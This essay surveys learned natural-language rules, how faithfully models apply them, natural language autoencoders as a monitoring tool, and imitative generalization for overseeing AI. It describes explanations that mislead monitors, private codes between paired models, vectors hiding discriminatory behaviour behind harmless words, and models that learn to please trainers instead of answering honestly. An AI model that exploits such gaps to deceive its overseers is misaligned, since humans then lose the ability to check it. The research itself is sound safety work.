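Better search would not help with tasks where an exact statement of the pattern is too long to be useful. Suppose that 101 independent cues each indicate the right answer 55 percent of the time. A majority vote of all 101 would be right 84 percent of the time, but a vote of any five would be right only 59 percent of the time. A sentence that mentions only five of the cues therefore loses most of the possible improvement over guessing, even if the sentence is true.

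Zhou and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned networks did better on the hotel reviews because individual word frequencies distinguish fake reviews from genuine ones. Earlier researchers had found that the word "future" occurs more in fake reviews. One of HypoGeniC's hypotheses was that mentions of future travel plans indicate a genuine review. Both could be true, since a reviewer may also use the word to say they will never stay at a hotel in the future. A network can use the word's frequency without an explanation, whereas a language model asked for a hypothesis tends to produce a reason that makes sense to people.

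Even a complete list of cues doesn't show how much each one matters. Many of the artificial datasets in *HypoBench* come from logistic regression, a formula that multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results. In one example, a writer's criticism of mainstream parties counts against the prediction that they vote Democratic, but their opposition to corporate tax cuts and support for social justice outweigh it. A sentence can give the direction of each effect, but without the sizes an interpreter can't tell which prediction the cues favor overall. Zhong and colleagues solve this problem for a few predicates by attaching a numerical weight to each. With hundreds of predicates, a person could read them all, weights included, and still be unable to predict the result.

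Perceptual categories are another problem, because a category may have a name but no known definition. A sentence with the word "frog" works if the interpreter already recognizes frogs. If it doesn't, the learner has to define the category in simpler terms. This can go badly, as it did when GPT-4 wrote long conditions on individual cells for grid puzzles.

Some predictive features are invisible to people. In 2018, Google researchers trained a network to identify a person's sex from a photograph of the retina, which eye doctors could not do. In 2019, MIT researchers isolated such features more directly. They altered photographs too slightly for people to notice, so that a network would misclassify them, for example a dog as a cat. They then labelled the dog "cat" and trained a new network only on images relabelled in this way. The labels looked wrong to people, yet the new network classified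 unaltered photographs far better than chance. A proposer that described what people see in the training images could not have found the pattern.

Networks may also develop concepts for which people have no word. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers looked for such concepts in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They represented each concept as a vector in the network's activations and kept those found in AlphaZero's games but not in human games. They then showed four grandmasters chess positions with AlphaZero's moves, without defining the concepts in words, and the grandmasters got better at solving similar positions. People can therefore learn some machine concepts that have no name, but a learner restricted to existing words could not easily state them. If it invented a word, the word's meaning would depend on examples or on the interpreter's weights, so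 a new reader could not understand it from the sentence alone.

Researchers can use concept bottleneck models to measure how much accuracy is lost by restricting a model to a fixed vocabulary. In 2020, researchers at Stanford and Google found that these models assessed arthritis in knee X-rays about as accurately as unrestricted networks did, using features that radiologists already recorded. On bird photographs, with a list of features such as wing colour, the models made somewhat more errors than unrestricted networks. The fixed vocabulary therefore reduced accuracy only slightly where specialists had already named the features that matter.

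### Conditions that favour each kind of learner

Natural-language hypotheses do best when labelled examples are scarce and the interpreter already understands the subject. This prior knowledge favours plausible sentences, which reduces overfitting when the world is as expected but slows learning when the truth is surprising. Liu, Huang and colleagues reversed the rules of their college-admission task so that, for example, an F in mathematics led to admission where an A had before. Three of the four models still found the reversed rules when these were simple, but average scores for all four fell below 15 percent as the rules became more complicated.

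The interpreter also has to suit the hypotheses. The sentences Qwen wrote were 78.0 percent accurate on the shifted sets when Qwen applied them, and 64.7 percent accurate when GPT-4o mini did. An exact interpreter removes this problem, which is one reason programs work well for counting and for rules with several steps.

The amount of computation available can change which method does better. In the ARC experiment, program writing initially solved more puzzles than direct prediction when the system could test 2,048 programs per puzzle. When Li and colleagues reduced the computation to fit a competition's limits, direct prediction solved more than twice as many puzzles as program writing. Someone who can use a lot of computation on each new task, and needs little to check each candidate, has more reason to search for a rule.

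Opaque learners do best with many labelled examples from the same source as the future cases, particularly when the evidence is perceptual or spread over many weak cues. Their advantage is least reliable under distribution shift. In the review and *HypoBench* experiments, the accuracy of the fine-tuned networks fell by 7 to 11 points on data from new sources, while that of the best written hypotheses stayed the same or rose slightly.

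A designer can sometimes combine the two approaches. The system runs a rule as a program on the training examples and falls back on direct prediction if the rule fails. On ARC, this combination solved 56.8 percent of puzzles, close to the average person's 60.2 percent, while neither approach passed 43 percent alone. About 9 percent of the programs that fitted all the training examples still gave a wrong answer on the test grid. When the system falls back on direct prediction, it gives no rule for a person to inspect.

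## Whether a learned sentence means what it says

A person who inspects a learned rule can foresee what the system will do only if the interpreter applies the rule as that person would. We can turn this condition into a measurement. Let f(x; w) be the interpreter's prediction for input x when it uses the sentence w, and let r(x; w) be the prediction of a person who applies the same sentence. The faithfulness of w is the probability that the two agree on an input drawn from the cases of interest:

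faithfulness(w) = P( f(x; w) = r(x; w) )

This formula does not include the correct output, so a faithful rule can be wrong. If the task is to form plurals, "Add 's' to the end of each word" is faithful when the interpreter turns "child" into "childs", although the correct answer is "children". A rule can also be accurate but unfaithful. If the task is to give antonyms, "Reverse the input" is accurate when the interpreter turns "won" into "lost", but it is unfaithful because reversing the letters would give "now".

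High accuracy only loosely limits how often the interpreter and the person disagree. If a task has two possible labels and they are each right in 90 percent of cases, they can still disagree in up to 20 percent, and those may include the cases the person wanted to check.

An interpreter can read a sentence differently from a person for several reasons. It may add knowledge the sentence doesn't state. It may respond to features of the string other than its meaning, such as a particular phrasing. Or, if it was trained together with the proposer, the two may have developed a private code, in which words carry information they don't carry in ordinary English. The cause is rarely clear from the outputs alone. When the 2017 string-editing system inferred "drop last two" and dropped one letter, any of these could have been the cause.

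Some unstated knowledge is unavoidable, since people also fill gaps when they read. It becomes a problem when the interpreter fills a gap differently. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *BCL*, give an example from information extraction, where a system finds names in a text and labels them. A model may take the label "Person" to cover words like "father" or "friend", while a particular dataset uses it only for public figures such as athletes and politicians.

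### Vectors whose nearest words describe another task

A researcher can get a sentence by training an opaque hypothesis and then translating it into words. Trained prompt vectors seem suited to this because each word in a language model's vocabulary also has a vector. The researcher can replace each trained vector with the word whose vector is closest and read the result.

Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed how badly this can go. They trained vectors to solve one task while keeping them close to the words of an unrelated text:

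total loss = task loss + γ × distance from the vectors of the chosen text

The weight γ was usually 0.01. The model was a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. Of the 62 texts, 32 described other tasks and 30 were random sentences from a large collection. The last column of the table measures how closely the nearest words matched the chosen text, where 100 is a perfect match.

| Task | Accuracy with no chosen text | Accuracy near an unrelated text | Match with that text |
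|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two labels | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1 |
| Film reviews, five labels | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94.2 |
| News topics | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4 |
| Subjective or objective sentences | 90.5% | 89.2% | 95.9 |
| Types of question | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1 |

One set of vectors sorted news articles by topic with 89 percent accuracy, but its nearest words formed an instruction to draw a conclusion from two given facts. Another set rated films, and its nearest words were a line of computer code. Holding vectors near a correct description of the task lowered accuracy by roughly 1.5 percent on average, about as much as holding them near an irrelevant text.

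Khashabi and colleagues explain this by noting that infinitely many vectors share the same nearest word, and that a deep network can turn small differences between them into large differences in its output. Staying near the text also reduced accuracy less as the models grew, by 1.2 percent with the smallest GPT-2 and 0.2 percent with the largest. They warn that a company could rank job applicants with vectors that discriminate against a minority, and show its customers the harmless nearest words.

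The interpreter in these experiments never received the words, however. If someone had typed them into the prompt, the model would have received slightly different vectors and probably behaved differently. The experiments therefore show that a sentence translated from an opaque hypothesis need not describe it, not that language models misread sentences. The system has to run on the sentence itself. Zhong and colleagues' method for describing datasets does this, because it discards its vectors once it has found the sentences.

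### Strings that work without making sense

Even when a system runs on the text itself, its behavior may not depend on what the text means. Melamed and McCabe (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, report that many ordinary prompts can be replaced by strings that people can't understand but that make a language model behave in much the same way. They searched for the string that best accounts for the original prompt's outputs. These "evil twins" work for reasons that a reader can't see, as do the incoherent image prompts that Akinwande and colleagues found by greedy search.

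Unintelligible strings show that an interpreter responds to features of text that people don't notice. This is a problem for readable hypotheses because a fluent sentence may have such features too, and readers are less likely to suspect them there than in an unintelligible string.

*Evil twins are not that evil* (2024) cites cases in which such strings, found with one model, also worked on much larger ones. A rule that works with a second model may therefore owe its success to a quirk that both models share. The same paper describes mixed evidence on word order. In one earlier study, rearranging the tokens harmed the performance of machine-made prompts more than that of natural ones, while in another the result depended on the model family.

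A system can also depend on a particular phrasing of ordinary sentences. *Measuring Language Transfer in Robot Policies* (2026) tested a robot-control network that had learned to follow machine-translated Greek instructions. Its performance fell by an average of 40 percent (63, 31 and 26 percent in three runs) when the instructions came from a different translator, even though a Greek speaker would understand both versions to mean the same actions. Rewording the English instructions lowered performance by only 5 percent.

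### One model describes, another rebuilds

Private codes need a proposer and an interpreter that adapt to each other. The most closely studied example comes from Anthropic. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained pairs of language models to put another model's internal state into English. The first, the verbalizer, receives a vector of activations h, taken from one layer of the target model at one token, and writes an explanation z of a few short paragraphs. The second, the reconstructor, reads only z and tries to rebuild h. Training reduces the average squared distance

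‖ h − R(z) ‖²

where R(z) is the rebuilt vector. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained. It is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average activation.

Each explanation describes one activation, so it is not a hypothesis about a task. But the reconstructor depends on the verbalizer's text as an interpreter depends on a proposer's sentence, and researchers can use the pair to test whether such a text can be trusted.

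The training objective does not require readable English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore gave both models a warm start by training them on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text before each activation. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the verbalizer for explanations from which the reconstructor could rebuild the activation, and penalized it for drifting from its initial style. This raised the score from between 0.3 and 0.4 to between 0.6 and 0.8. In early runs without the warm start, the text sometimes became garbled even as the reconstructions improved.

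The researchers tested for a private code by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. The reconstruction score fell only slightly, so the reconstructor was not relying on exact wording or word order. They also edited explanations to see whether the target model's behaviour would change to match. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", they changed the rabbit in the explanation to a mouse, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then switched to the new rhyme about half the time.

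### The relabelling argument

Denamganaï (2026) proves in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that a good reconstruction score cannot guarantee that the explanations mean what they appear to mean. The proof only requires swapping texts consistently.

1. Take a verbalizer V and a reconstructor R. For an activation h, the pair produces the reconstruction R(V(h)).
2. Choose a one-to-one relabelling σ of all possible texts. For example, σ might exchange every text about trademarks with the matching text about copyright.
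3. Apply the relabelling to everything the verbalizer writes, so that the explanation becomes σ(V(h)).
4. Let the new reconstructor undo the relabelling before it does anything else. It now computes R(σ⁻¹(z)) for an explanation z.
5. The new pair rebuilds R(σ⁻¹(σ(V(h)))), which is just R(V(h)). Every reconstruction is the same as before, so every score computed from the reconstructions is the same too.
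6. A person reads the relabelled explanation without undoing anything. If the conversation was about trademarks, the person concludes that it was about copyright.

Paraphrasing would not expose this swap. A reworded or translated text about copyright is still about copyright, and the new reconstructor would still convert it back to trademarks. Paraphrase tests can detect a code hidden in the wording, but detecting a consistent exchange of meanings requires comparing the text with the facts.

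The argument proves that such pairs can exist, not that training produces them. A warm start on ordinary English makes a wholesale exchange unlikely, and Denamganaï notes that good reconstruction and trustworthy text might still occur together in the pairs people actually train.

In *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026), Zhang and Turner trained one pair on the usual summaries and another on summaries that Claude had written to be false. The second pair scored 0.68 on reconstruction, almost the same as the first pair's 0.70, although a judge found only 0.7 percent of its claims true of the source text, compared with 7.6 percent for the first pair. Even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, so this isn't a pure relabelling. Zhang and Turner suggest that these correct details may be enough to rebuild the activation, or that the false claims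 may vary with the text in a pattern the reconstructor can learn.

In the same experiments, when every summary in the warm start ended with a call to destroy Carthage, reinforcement learning removed the sentence from all explanations within 100 steps. A sentence that never changes doesn't help with reconstruction and takes up some of the limited space. It is reassuring that training removes useless text, but training gives the model no incentive to remove false text that helps with reconstruction.

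Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, checked the explanations produced by four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open-weight models. The source text contradicted or failed to support between 76 and 93 percent of the claims. Yet a judge who saw only an explanation could pick the real continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96 percent of the time. One explanation gave a singer three different real names, all wrong, but still made clear that the passage concerned someone's real name. When Lek and colleagues retrained three pairs themselves, unsupported claims and badly written passages became more common as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims with the larger Claude models.

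Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a text can contain enough information to pick out an activation and still describe wrongly what the activation does. Reconstruction tests only whether the text picks out the activation. To test the description, they prefer intervention, in which a researcher changes the state and checks whether the model's behaviour changes as the explanation predicts. The rhyme experiment comes close to this, but they point out that a successful edit shows only that the state affects the output, not that it is a plan or a belief, as the explanation may have called it.

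### Telling true accounts from close false ones

Denamganaï directly measured how much the explanations help a reader decide what is true. The experiment used the open-weight models Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, with their released autoencoders and just under 100 conversations for each model. A language model wrote short true accounts of each conversation, then produced up to eight altered versions of each account by changing one or two claims. Another language model, acting as the judge, read the explanation of an activation near the end of the conversation and picked the account that seemed true.

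A judge can sometimes guess the true account from the way the rivals differ from it. Denamganaï therefore repeated the test with an explanation from a different conversation, which gives a floor, and reports the share of the remaining distance that the right explanation closes:

gain = (score − floor) / (1 − floor)

The judge ranked the true account above a rival 61.5 percent of the time when it read Qwen's explanations. The floor was 56.3 percent, so the judge gained 12 percent of the possible improvement over the floor (0.052 / 0.437). It gained about 25 percent with Gemma's explanations, and 92 to 100 percent when it read the conversation itself.

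The explanations were much better at identifying the conversation. When the alternatives were true accounts of other conversations, the judge using Qwen's explanations ranked the right account higher 86 percent of the time. This is what one would expect from the training objective, which rewards a text for identifying one activation and never for ruling out a similar but false description.

The comparison with the transcript is somewhat unfair. Denamganaï kept only rivals that a model reading the transcript had rejected, which partly guaranteed a high score for the transcript. The missing details may also have been hard to recover from the activation. A simple classifier that read Qwen's activations directly gained only 17 percent, and less when the true account was reworded.

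The low gains could also come from a private code shared by the verbalizer and reconstructor, which Denamganaï tested by swapping reconstructors. If Qwen's pair shared a code, Qwen's reconstructor should gain more from Qwen's explanations than Gemma's reconstructor, which had never trained with Qwen's verbalizer, but it didn't. On Gemma's explanations, Gemma's reconstructor did better than Qwen's by 12 points, but this advantage reversed when the true account was paraphrased. Both autoencoders did poorly on close rivals and only Gemma's showed signs of a code, so a code can't be the main reason for the low gains.

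Training can fix part of the problem. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, added a reward for true claims and a penalty for false ones during a short final phase of training. The explanations became substantially more accurate, with little loss on most other tests. When they applied the reward throughout training, the text became vague, which is an easy way to avoid false claims.

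### Which learners can develop a private code

The relabelling argument depends on step 4, in which the reader of the text changes to match its writer, so it applies most directly to systems that train the two together. These include natural language autoencoders and the reward-trained pairs in which Jacob, Lewis and Andreas found that words drifted from their ordinary use.

A fixed interpreter prevents that step. If a proposer started writing "sort the list" for tasks that require reversing it, Python or a frozen language model would sort the list, the outputs would be wrong, and the search would reject the sentence. Most rule searches and prompt optimizers since 2023 use a fixed interpreter, as did L3 after its first phase of training. A training loop that revises prompts while also updating the model's weights loses this protection, because the weights can adapt to whatever the prompts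 contain.

A fixed interpreter prevents the two sides from inventing a new code, but it may already interpret some sentences differently from people. A search that tests hundreds of candidate sentences will keep the ones that work, including any that work because the interpreter misinterprets them.

### Four ways to test a rule

These failures suggest practical checks that anyone can run on a learned sentence. The table applies them to "reverse the list".

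| Test | Example | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase the rule | "Write the list backwards" | The outputs change |
| Negate or alter the rule | "Leave the list in its original order" | The outputs stay the same |
| Change the interpreter | Give the same sentence to a different model | The outputs change |
| Have people apply the rule | Ask several people to process new lists | Their outputs differ from the interpreter's |

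In a paraphrase test, someone other than the model that proposed the rule should reword it, as in the Greek experiment, because the model's own paraphrase may share the original's habits of phrasing. It also helps to record what the system does when it doesn't follow the reworded sentence. In the Greek experiment, the robot completed the wrong task in 42 attempts when given Greek instructions, and in 29 of those it put the bowl on top of the cabinet. The researchers concluded that the robot was falling back on one over-practised action rather than moving at random.

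Negating a rule reveals when an interpreter ignores it and relies on what it already knows. If a prompt for detecting fake reviews works equally well after its advice is reversed, its performance did not come from the advice. However, language models sometimes handle "not" badly, so replacing one specific claim with another, as with the rabbit and the mouse, often gives a clearer result.

Liu, Cai and colleagues ran a test of this kind on information extraction and also changed the interpreter. Their system learns rules that divide each label into more specific categories, for example that athletes count as "Person". The weighted rules evolve much like the particles in the Bayesian systems, with a language model rewriting the best ones. When the researchers randomly reassigned the categories to the wrong labels, performance fell consistently, so the meaning of the rules mattered, not just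 the presence of extra text in the prompt.

They also gave rules learned with two small models to GPT-3.5 Turbo, without adjustment. The table shows F1 scores (0 to 100) for finding and labelling names in two collections of text.

| Model that applies the rules | Source of the rules | CoNLL-2003 | ACE 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | no rules, one worked example | 62.8 | 35.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Qwen-2.5-7B | 72.8 | 46.9 |
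| GPT-3.5 Turbo | no rules | 73.4 | 51.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-3.1-8B | 74.6 | 52.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Qwen-2.5-7B | 75.8 | 53.0 |

Liu, Cai and colleagues conclude that the rules capture patterns that do not depend on one model. Qwen's rules did improve GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores, but only by about 2 points, compared with 10 and 11 for Qwen itself. The larger model may already have inferred most of the rules without being given them, or much of the original gain may have depended on how Qwen responds to them. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Success with a second model also doesn't prove that people would read the rules the same way, since evil twins transfer too. A failed transfer is ambiguous as well, because the new model may be worse at following instructions.

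Only the last test measures faithfulness as defined above, because it compares the interpreter with people. It is also the most expensive. If people and the interpreter agree on all of 100 randomly chosen cases, we can be 95 percent confident that they disagree on at most about 3 percent of such cases. Lowering that limit to 0.3 percent takes about 1,000 cases with no disagreements.

Random test cases are also likely to miss rare disagreements like the one in Khashabi and colleagues' hiring example, where the harmed group may not appear in the sample at all. A tester can do better by working out how the sentence might be misread and choosing inputs for which the readings give different outputs. For "Reverse the input", the single word "won" is enough to distinguish reversing the letters, which gives "now", from reversing the word order, which leaves it unchanged.

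## Letting people judge the hypothesis: imitative generalization

If an interpreter applies a written rule as people would, anyone who reads the rule can foresee its predictions and reject it if it is bad, before a system acts on it. This would help most when nobody can check the predictions directly, as with forecasts for the next ten years. The argument for overseeing AI systems this way has four premises.

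| Premise | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|
| The text determines the predictions. | People approve one rule and the system follows another. |
| People can judge whether the text is plausible. | They approve bad rules, or reject true ones that sound odd. |
| The system performs about as well as an opaque one. | Developers use the opaque system, which gives people nothing to read. |
| The search does not favour texts that merely look plausible. | The rules that reach the reader are mostly ones the reader will misjudge. |

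Experiments have had mixed results on whether interpreters follow the text and whether readable rules are as accurate as opaque ones. Researchers have hardly tested how well people judge learned rules, or how a search affects that judgement.

The more rules a system searches, the more likely it is to find a bad one that people approve. Suppose people mistakenly approve one bad rule in 1,000. The risk is small if they review a single proposal. But if the system searches through 100,000 bad rules that all fit the training data, people would approve about 100 of them. A search that returns the rule people rate highest will probably return one of these, unless a good rule rates higher.

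### Learning the prior

In *Learning the prior* (2020), Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed making human judgement part of the search. He considers a set D of past cases with known outcomes, such as old forecasts, and a set D* of new cases, such as questions about the coming years. The usual method is to train a network on D and apply it to D*. If the two sets differ, the answers depend on the network's inductive bias, which may be quite unlike the judgement of a sensible person who had studied D.

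Beth Barnes, who worked on the idea with Christiano at OpenAI, called it imitative generalization. Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, considers models that have learned more than their supervisors. Developers can train such a model only on questions where people can recognize a good answer. On those questions, a model that imitates human answers scores as well as one that gives the best answers available. The imitating model may then keep giving human-like answers to questions where it could do better. In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI risk, Barnes adds that errors in the training data favour a model that works out what its trainers will mark as correct over an honest one, because it reproduces their errors and so scores higher.

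One way to avoid this is to have people study D and answer the new questions themselves. If there are too many questions, people can answer a random sample, and a network can learn to imitate them on the rest. But nobody can study billions of examples. Christiano's solution is to put the lessons of D into a text z, perhaps a few pages of assumptions, forecasting methods and estimates, which people take as given when they answer. The best text is

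z* = arg max over z of [ log p_H(z) + Σ over (x, y) in D of log p_H(y | x, z) ]

Here p_H(z) is the probability people give to the text before they see the data, and p_H(y | x, z) is the probability they give to the answer y for case x if they assume z is true. This is Bayes' rule in logarithms, with people supplying both the prior and the likelihood. In Ellis's model of the number game, by contrast, the prior came from a language model or from fitted weights. The text can also express uncertainty, for example by stating that a quantity lies between 2 and 3.

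People can't rate every text the search might consider, so Barnes has networks imitate their ratings:

1. People compare texts for plausibility, and compare possible answers to a question on the assumption that a given text is true. One network learns to predict the first kind of judgement and another the second.
2. A search uses both networks to look for the text with the highest total.
3. When the search reaches new kinds of text, people judge some of those too, and the networks train on the new judgements.
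4. People use z* to answer a random sample of the questions in D*. A final network learns to imitate these answers and handles the remaining questions.

The final network only answers questions from the same source as its training questions. People reading z* do the riskier generalization from D to D*. The interpreter is also trained directly for faithfulness, because its target is people's answers instead of the correct ones. One reader asked what would stop the interpreter from storing facts about the data in its own weights. Christiano replied that this would not improve its score, so any useful fact has to go into the text.

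### A husky on grass

Barnes illustrates the scheme with photographs of dogs. The labellers know what dogs are but not what the different breeds look like, and they have no guidebook. Every husky in the training photographs stands on snow, but some in the new photographs stand on grass. Two texts explain the training labels equally well, and the table lists illustrative scores for them in natural logarithms.

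| Text | Log prior | Log-likelihood of 200 training labels | Total | Probability of "husky" for a husky on grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A husky is any dog on white ground" | −20 | −2 | −22 | 2% |
| "A husky is a large, fluffy, wolf-like dog" | −8 | −2 | −10 | 97% |

With either text, a labeller gives each correct training label a probability of 99 percent, a log loss of 0.01 per photograph, so both texts fit the data equally well. But even people who have never heard of huskies expect a breed's name to depend on the dog and not on the ground beneath it. In the table, this expectation makes the second text about 160,000 (e¹²) times as probable as the first. Labellers who use the second text recognize the husky on grass, and the final network learns to do the same. Nothing in conventional training particularly favors the dog's features over the snow, so a conventional network may get the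 photograph wrong.

The two texts may not fit equally well, though, because "wolf-like" is vague and snow is easy to see. If the description of the dog gave each correct label a probability of only 95 percent, the snow rule would gain 0.041 per photograph and overtake it after about 290 photographs. Because the prior counts once and the fit counts for every example, human judgement decides only between texts that fit almost equally well when the dataset is large. A more precise description of huskies would solve the problem here, if the search found one.

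Barnes acknowledges that the example is artificial. A real developer would give the labellers a guide to dog breeds, or let them study the training photographs and make notes. The scheme is worth the effort only if people can't find the pattern in the examples but can use it once somebody has written it down.

### Why an explanation is not enough

One reader of Barnes's post suggested the simpler approach of training a model to predict outcomes and explain its reasoning, with rewards for correct predictions and penalties for explanations that sound suspicious. Barnes replied that nothing would make the explanation match the reasoning behind the predictions, so it might not reveal how the model would behave on new cases.

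With the huskies, such a model could detect snow, label every training photograph correctly and explain that huskies are large, fluffy and wolf-like. It would get perfect scores for both accuracy and plausibility, then fail on photographs taken on grass. Under imitative generalization, the same explanation scores well only if people who use it label the photographs correctly. If it leaves out something essential, their accuracy falls, and so does its score.

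### A text too long to read

A few pages might be enough for dog breeds, but not for everything a large network learns from its data. Christiano originally imagined z as something like a library. It might be trillions of words long, in which case another model would generate parts as needed.

People would then need AI help to use the text. In amplification, a person answers a hard question by delegating parts of it to AI assistants. In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a person judges between them. The debaters only need to quote the passages that matter for the case, such as those about wolf-like breeds when the photograph shows a wolf-like dog.

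But the assistants are networks too, and another reader objected that they might generalize badly from D to D*. Christiano replied that developers should train them on both sets of questions, or train separate assistants for each. A very long text could also contain passages that affect only the new questions, where nobody can check the results. Christiano expects the model that assesses plausibility to look for such passages, because pointing them out would show that the text is needlessly complicated. This works only if that model can find them.

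The search also gets harder as the text gets longer. Barnes suggests having people write and modify texts, then training a model to explore in the same way. But what Barnes considers the biggest problem is that words may be too inefficient for some kinds of knowledge. Diagrams can help with dogs, because people are good at seeing. It is much less clear what instructions would enable a person to predict how a protein folds. In the AXRP interview, Barnes says that writing out everything AlphaFold has learned would be "horribly inefficient". (AlphaFold is DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures.)

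### A prior for the whole text

To predict one label, a person may need only a few passages. The prior, however, applies to the whole text, and nobody can assess a library at a glance. Rating each sentence and multiplying the results doesn't work either, as Irving, in *Learning the smooth prior* (2022), shows with statements like these:

- Huskies are large, fluffy dogs and look rather like wolves.
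- Huskies are big, fluffy dogs that closely resemble wolves.
- Tomatoes are usually red.

Suppose each sentence has a probability of 0.9. The two husky sentences are true or false together, so their joint probability is also about 0.9. Adding the tomato sentence, which is independent of them, lowers it to about 0.81. Suppose the text instead contains 100 versions of the husky sentence. Multiplying their probabilities gives 0.00003, but the right answer is still about 0.9. This mistake would lower the text's score in the objective by 10.4, almost as much as the snow rule lost for being implausible.

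A program also couldn't simply sort the sentences into independent groups. A language model can turn the husky sentence into the tomato sentence through many tiny changes. Each version is closely related to its neighbours, but the first and last are unrelated, so there is no natural place to divide the chain.

Irving considers whether people could judge a few sentences at a time and have a program work out the rest. In general, small groups of sentences do not contain enough information. For example, three statements about the roll of a four-sided die could be that the result is 1 or 2, that it is 1 or 3, and that it is 2 or 3. Each is true half of the time, and each pair is true together a quarter of the time, but all three can never be true together. If the last statement is instead "1 or 4", the single and pairwise probabilities stay the same, but all three statements are true whenever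 the die shows 1. Someone who saw only pairs therefore could not tell a contradictory text from a consistent one.

Rohin Shah, who discussed the problem with Irving, proposed that two AI systems debate the probability. One might give the whole text a probability of 10⁻³⁰, the product of 10⁻¹³ for the first half and 10⁻¹⁷ for the second half given the first. The other might accept the figure for the first half but argue that the figure for the second should be 10⁻¹¹. They would then divide the second half in the same way, until they disagreed about a single sentence that a person could judge. Irving objects that the probability of that sentence still depends on the rest of the text, and that nobody knows how to show a person this dependence. Shah thinks the debaters could quote whatever is relevant, as they would from any large reference work.

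Irving is somewhat hopeful that a rule based on small groups could be approximately right, with a safety margin for its errors. Shah worries that a sufficiently capable system would find the cases where the approximation fails. Irving answers that this doesn't follow if the errors have a known limit. Programmers can prove such limits for some calculations with rounded numbers, and no system, however capable, can find an input that exceeds them, but nobody has proved a comparable limit for human judgements of text.

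Barnes suggests avoiding the total and asking people only whether a change makes a text more or less plausible. That would suit a search that edits one text step by step. People would still have to judge how the change fits with the rest of the text, and Barnes was unsure how serious this problem would be in practice.

### Judgement that is wrong or gamed

People often have poor intuitions about what is likely, and many scientific discoveries sounded absurd at first. Barnes responds that we have no better prior than the judgement of a person with good AI assistance. If that person concludes that a network's inductive bias is more reliable, they can use it instead. Barnes also argues that science advances mainly by collecting data, but that scientists still need a prior to choose among the endless theories that fit the data.

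This is a reasonable defence of using human judgement, but it does not show that the judgement is good enough. Assisted people could still be confidently wrong about which prior to trust. The reply also addresses only honest mistakes, whereas a search for high-scoring texts could find ones that people overrate.

In Barnes's scheme, the search optimizes against networks that imitate people, so it can exploit the networks' errors as well as people's own. The new judgements in step 3 are meant to correct this, but they can only cover a sample of the texts. When a reader asked whether an image classifier built this way would still be vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause mistakes, Christiano said it would. The final classifier learns to imitate people's answers, as ordinary image classifiers already do. The network that rates texts for plausibility presumably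 has the same weakness. Since searches have found meaningless strings that work as well as ordinary prompts, a search may also find texts that this network overrates.

The final network can fail too, even if people have chosen an excellent text. Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out in a comment on Christiano's post that random samples rarely reveal rare failures. Suppose a network learns from N human answers and then answers 10N more questions, with one chance in 10N of giving a catastrophic answer each time. It has about a 90 percent chance of giving no such answer during training, and will give one on average afterwards. Christiano agreed that the scheme controls only the average quality of the answers and that developers would need other methods for rare failures. One is adversarial training, which looks for inputs that make a network fail and trains the network on them. Christiano still saw progress,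 since people can't look for bad answers unless they can recognize them.

### When the text turns into a network

The most serious challenge to the idea is the condition that the system must perform as well as an opaque one. In a later comment on *Learning the prior*, Christiano wrote that a competitive z would have to look "quite a lot like the weights of a neural network", and that the proposal might in some sense just restate the original problem. Irving also thought this was likely.

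A text can even tell people to copy the output of a big neural network, a hypothesis Barnes mentions in the AXRP interview. This instruction is short and readable and might fit the training data very well, but people who follow it have to trust the network on new cases. They could give it a very low prior, but if the network's answers fit each of a million examples just 0.001 better than the best other readable text does, the instruction gains 1,000 in the total, far more than the 12 that separated the two husky texts. Barnes wants a text that sets out the network's useful knowledge to score higher than an instruction to trust the network, and thinks this may be achievable, but finds it "very confusing" how to represent such knowledge.

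Barnes therefore considers making z a network with written labels on its parts. For example, neuron 327 might be labelled as responding to dogs' ears. The search would adjust the weights and labels together, and people would judge whether the labelled network as a whole made sense. Barnes compares this to a blind person labelling photographs. Using only text, they would have to calculate edges and shapes pixel by pixel. With labelled detectors for ears, tails and fur, they could label the photographs without knowing how each detector works.

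Wrong labels can be hard to detect. If the detector labelled "pointy ears" responded to boats, people who relied on it would misclassify dogs, and the score would fall. But if a snow detector is labelled "husky", people still get every training photograph right. To catch the error, they would have to notice that it receives no signal from the detectors for ears, tails or fur. This means judging the structure of a network, which is much harder than judging a sentence about snow.

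At that point, imitative generalization resembles microscope AI, a proposal by the interpretability researcher Chris Olah. In Barnes's summary, researchers would examine a trained network, extract what it has learned and use that knowledge themselves, without running the network on real decisions. Barnes's version searches directly for a form that people can understand, whereas Olah's starts with an opaque network and translates it. Both need a way to make a network's contents intelligible, which neither provides.

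### The nearest experiment

Barnes described imitative generalization in 2021 as more of a research proposal than an algorithm, and told the AXRP podcast that no version yet seemed likely to work in practice. There is still very little evidence on whether it works. No published experiment appears to have carried out the whole scheme, in which people rate texts during the search and use the selected text on new cases, and a network is trained to imitate what they do.

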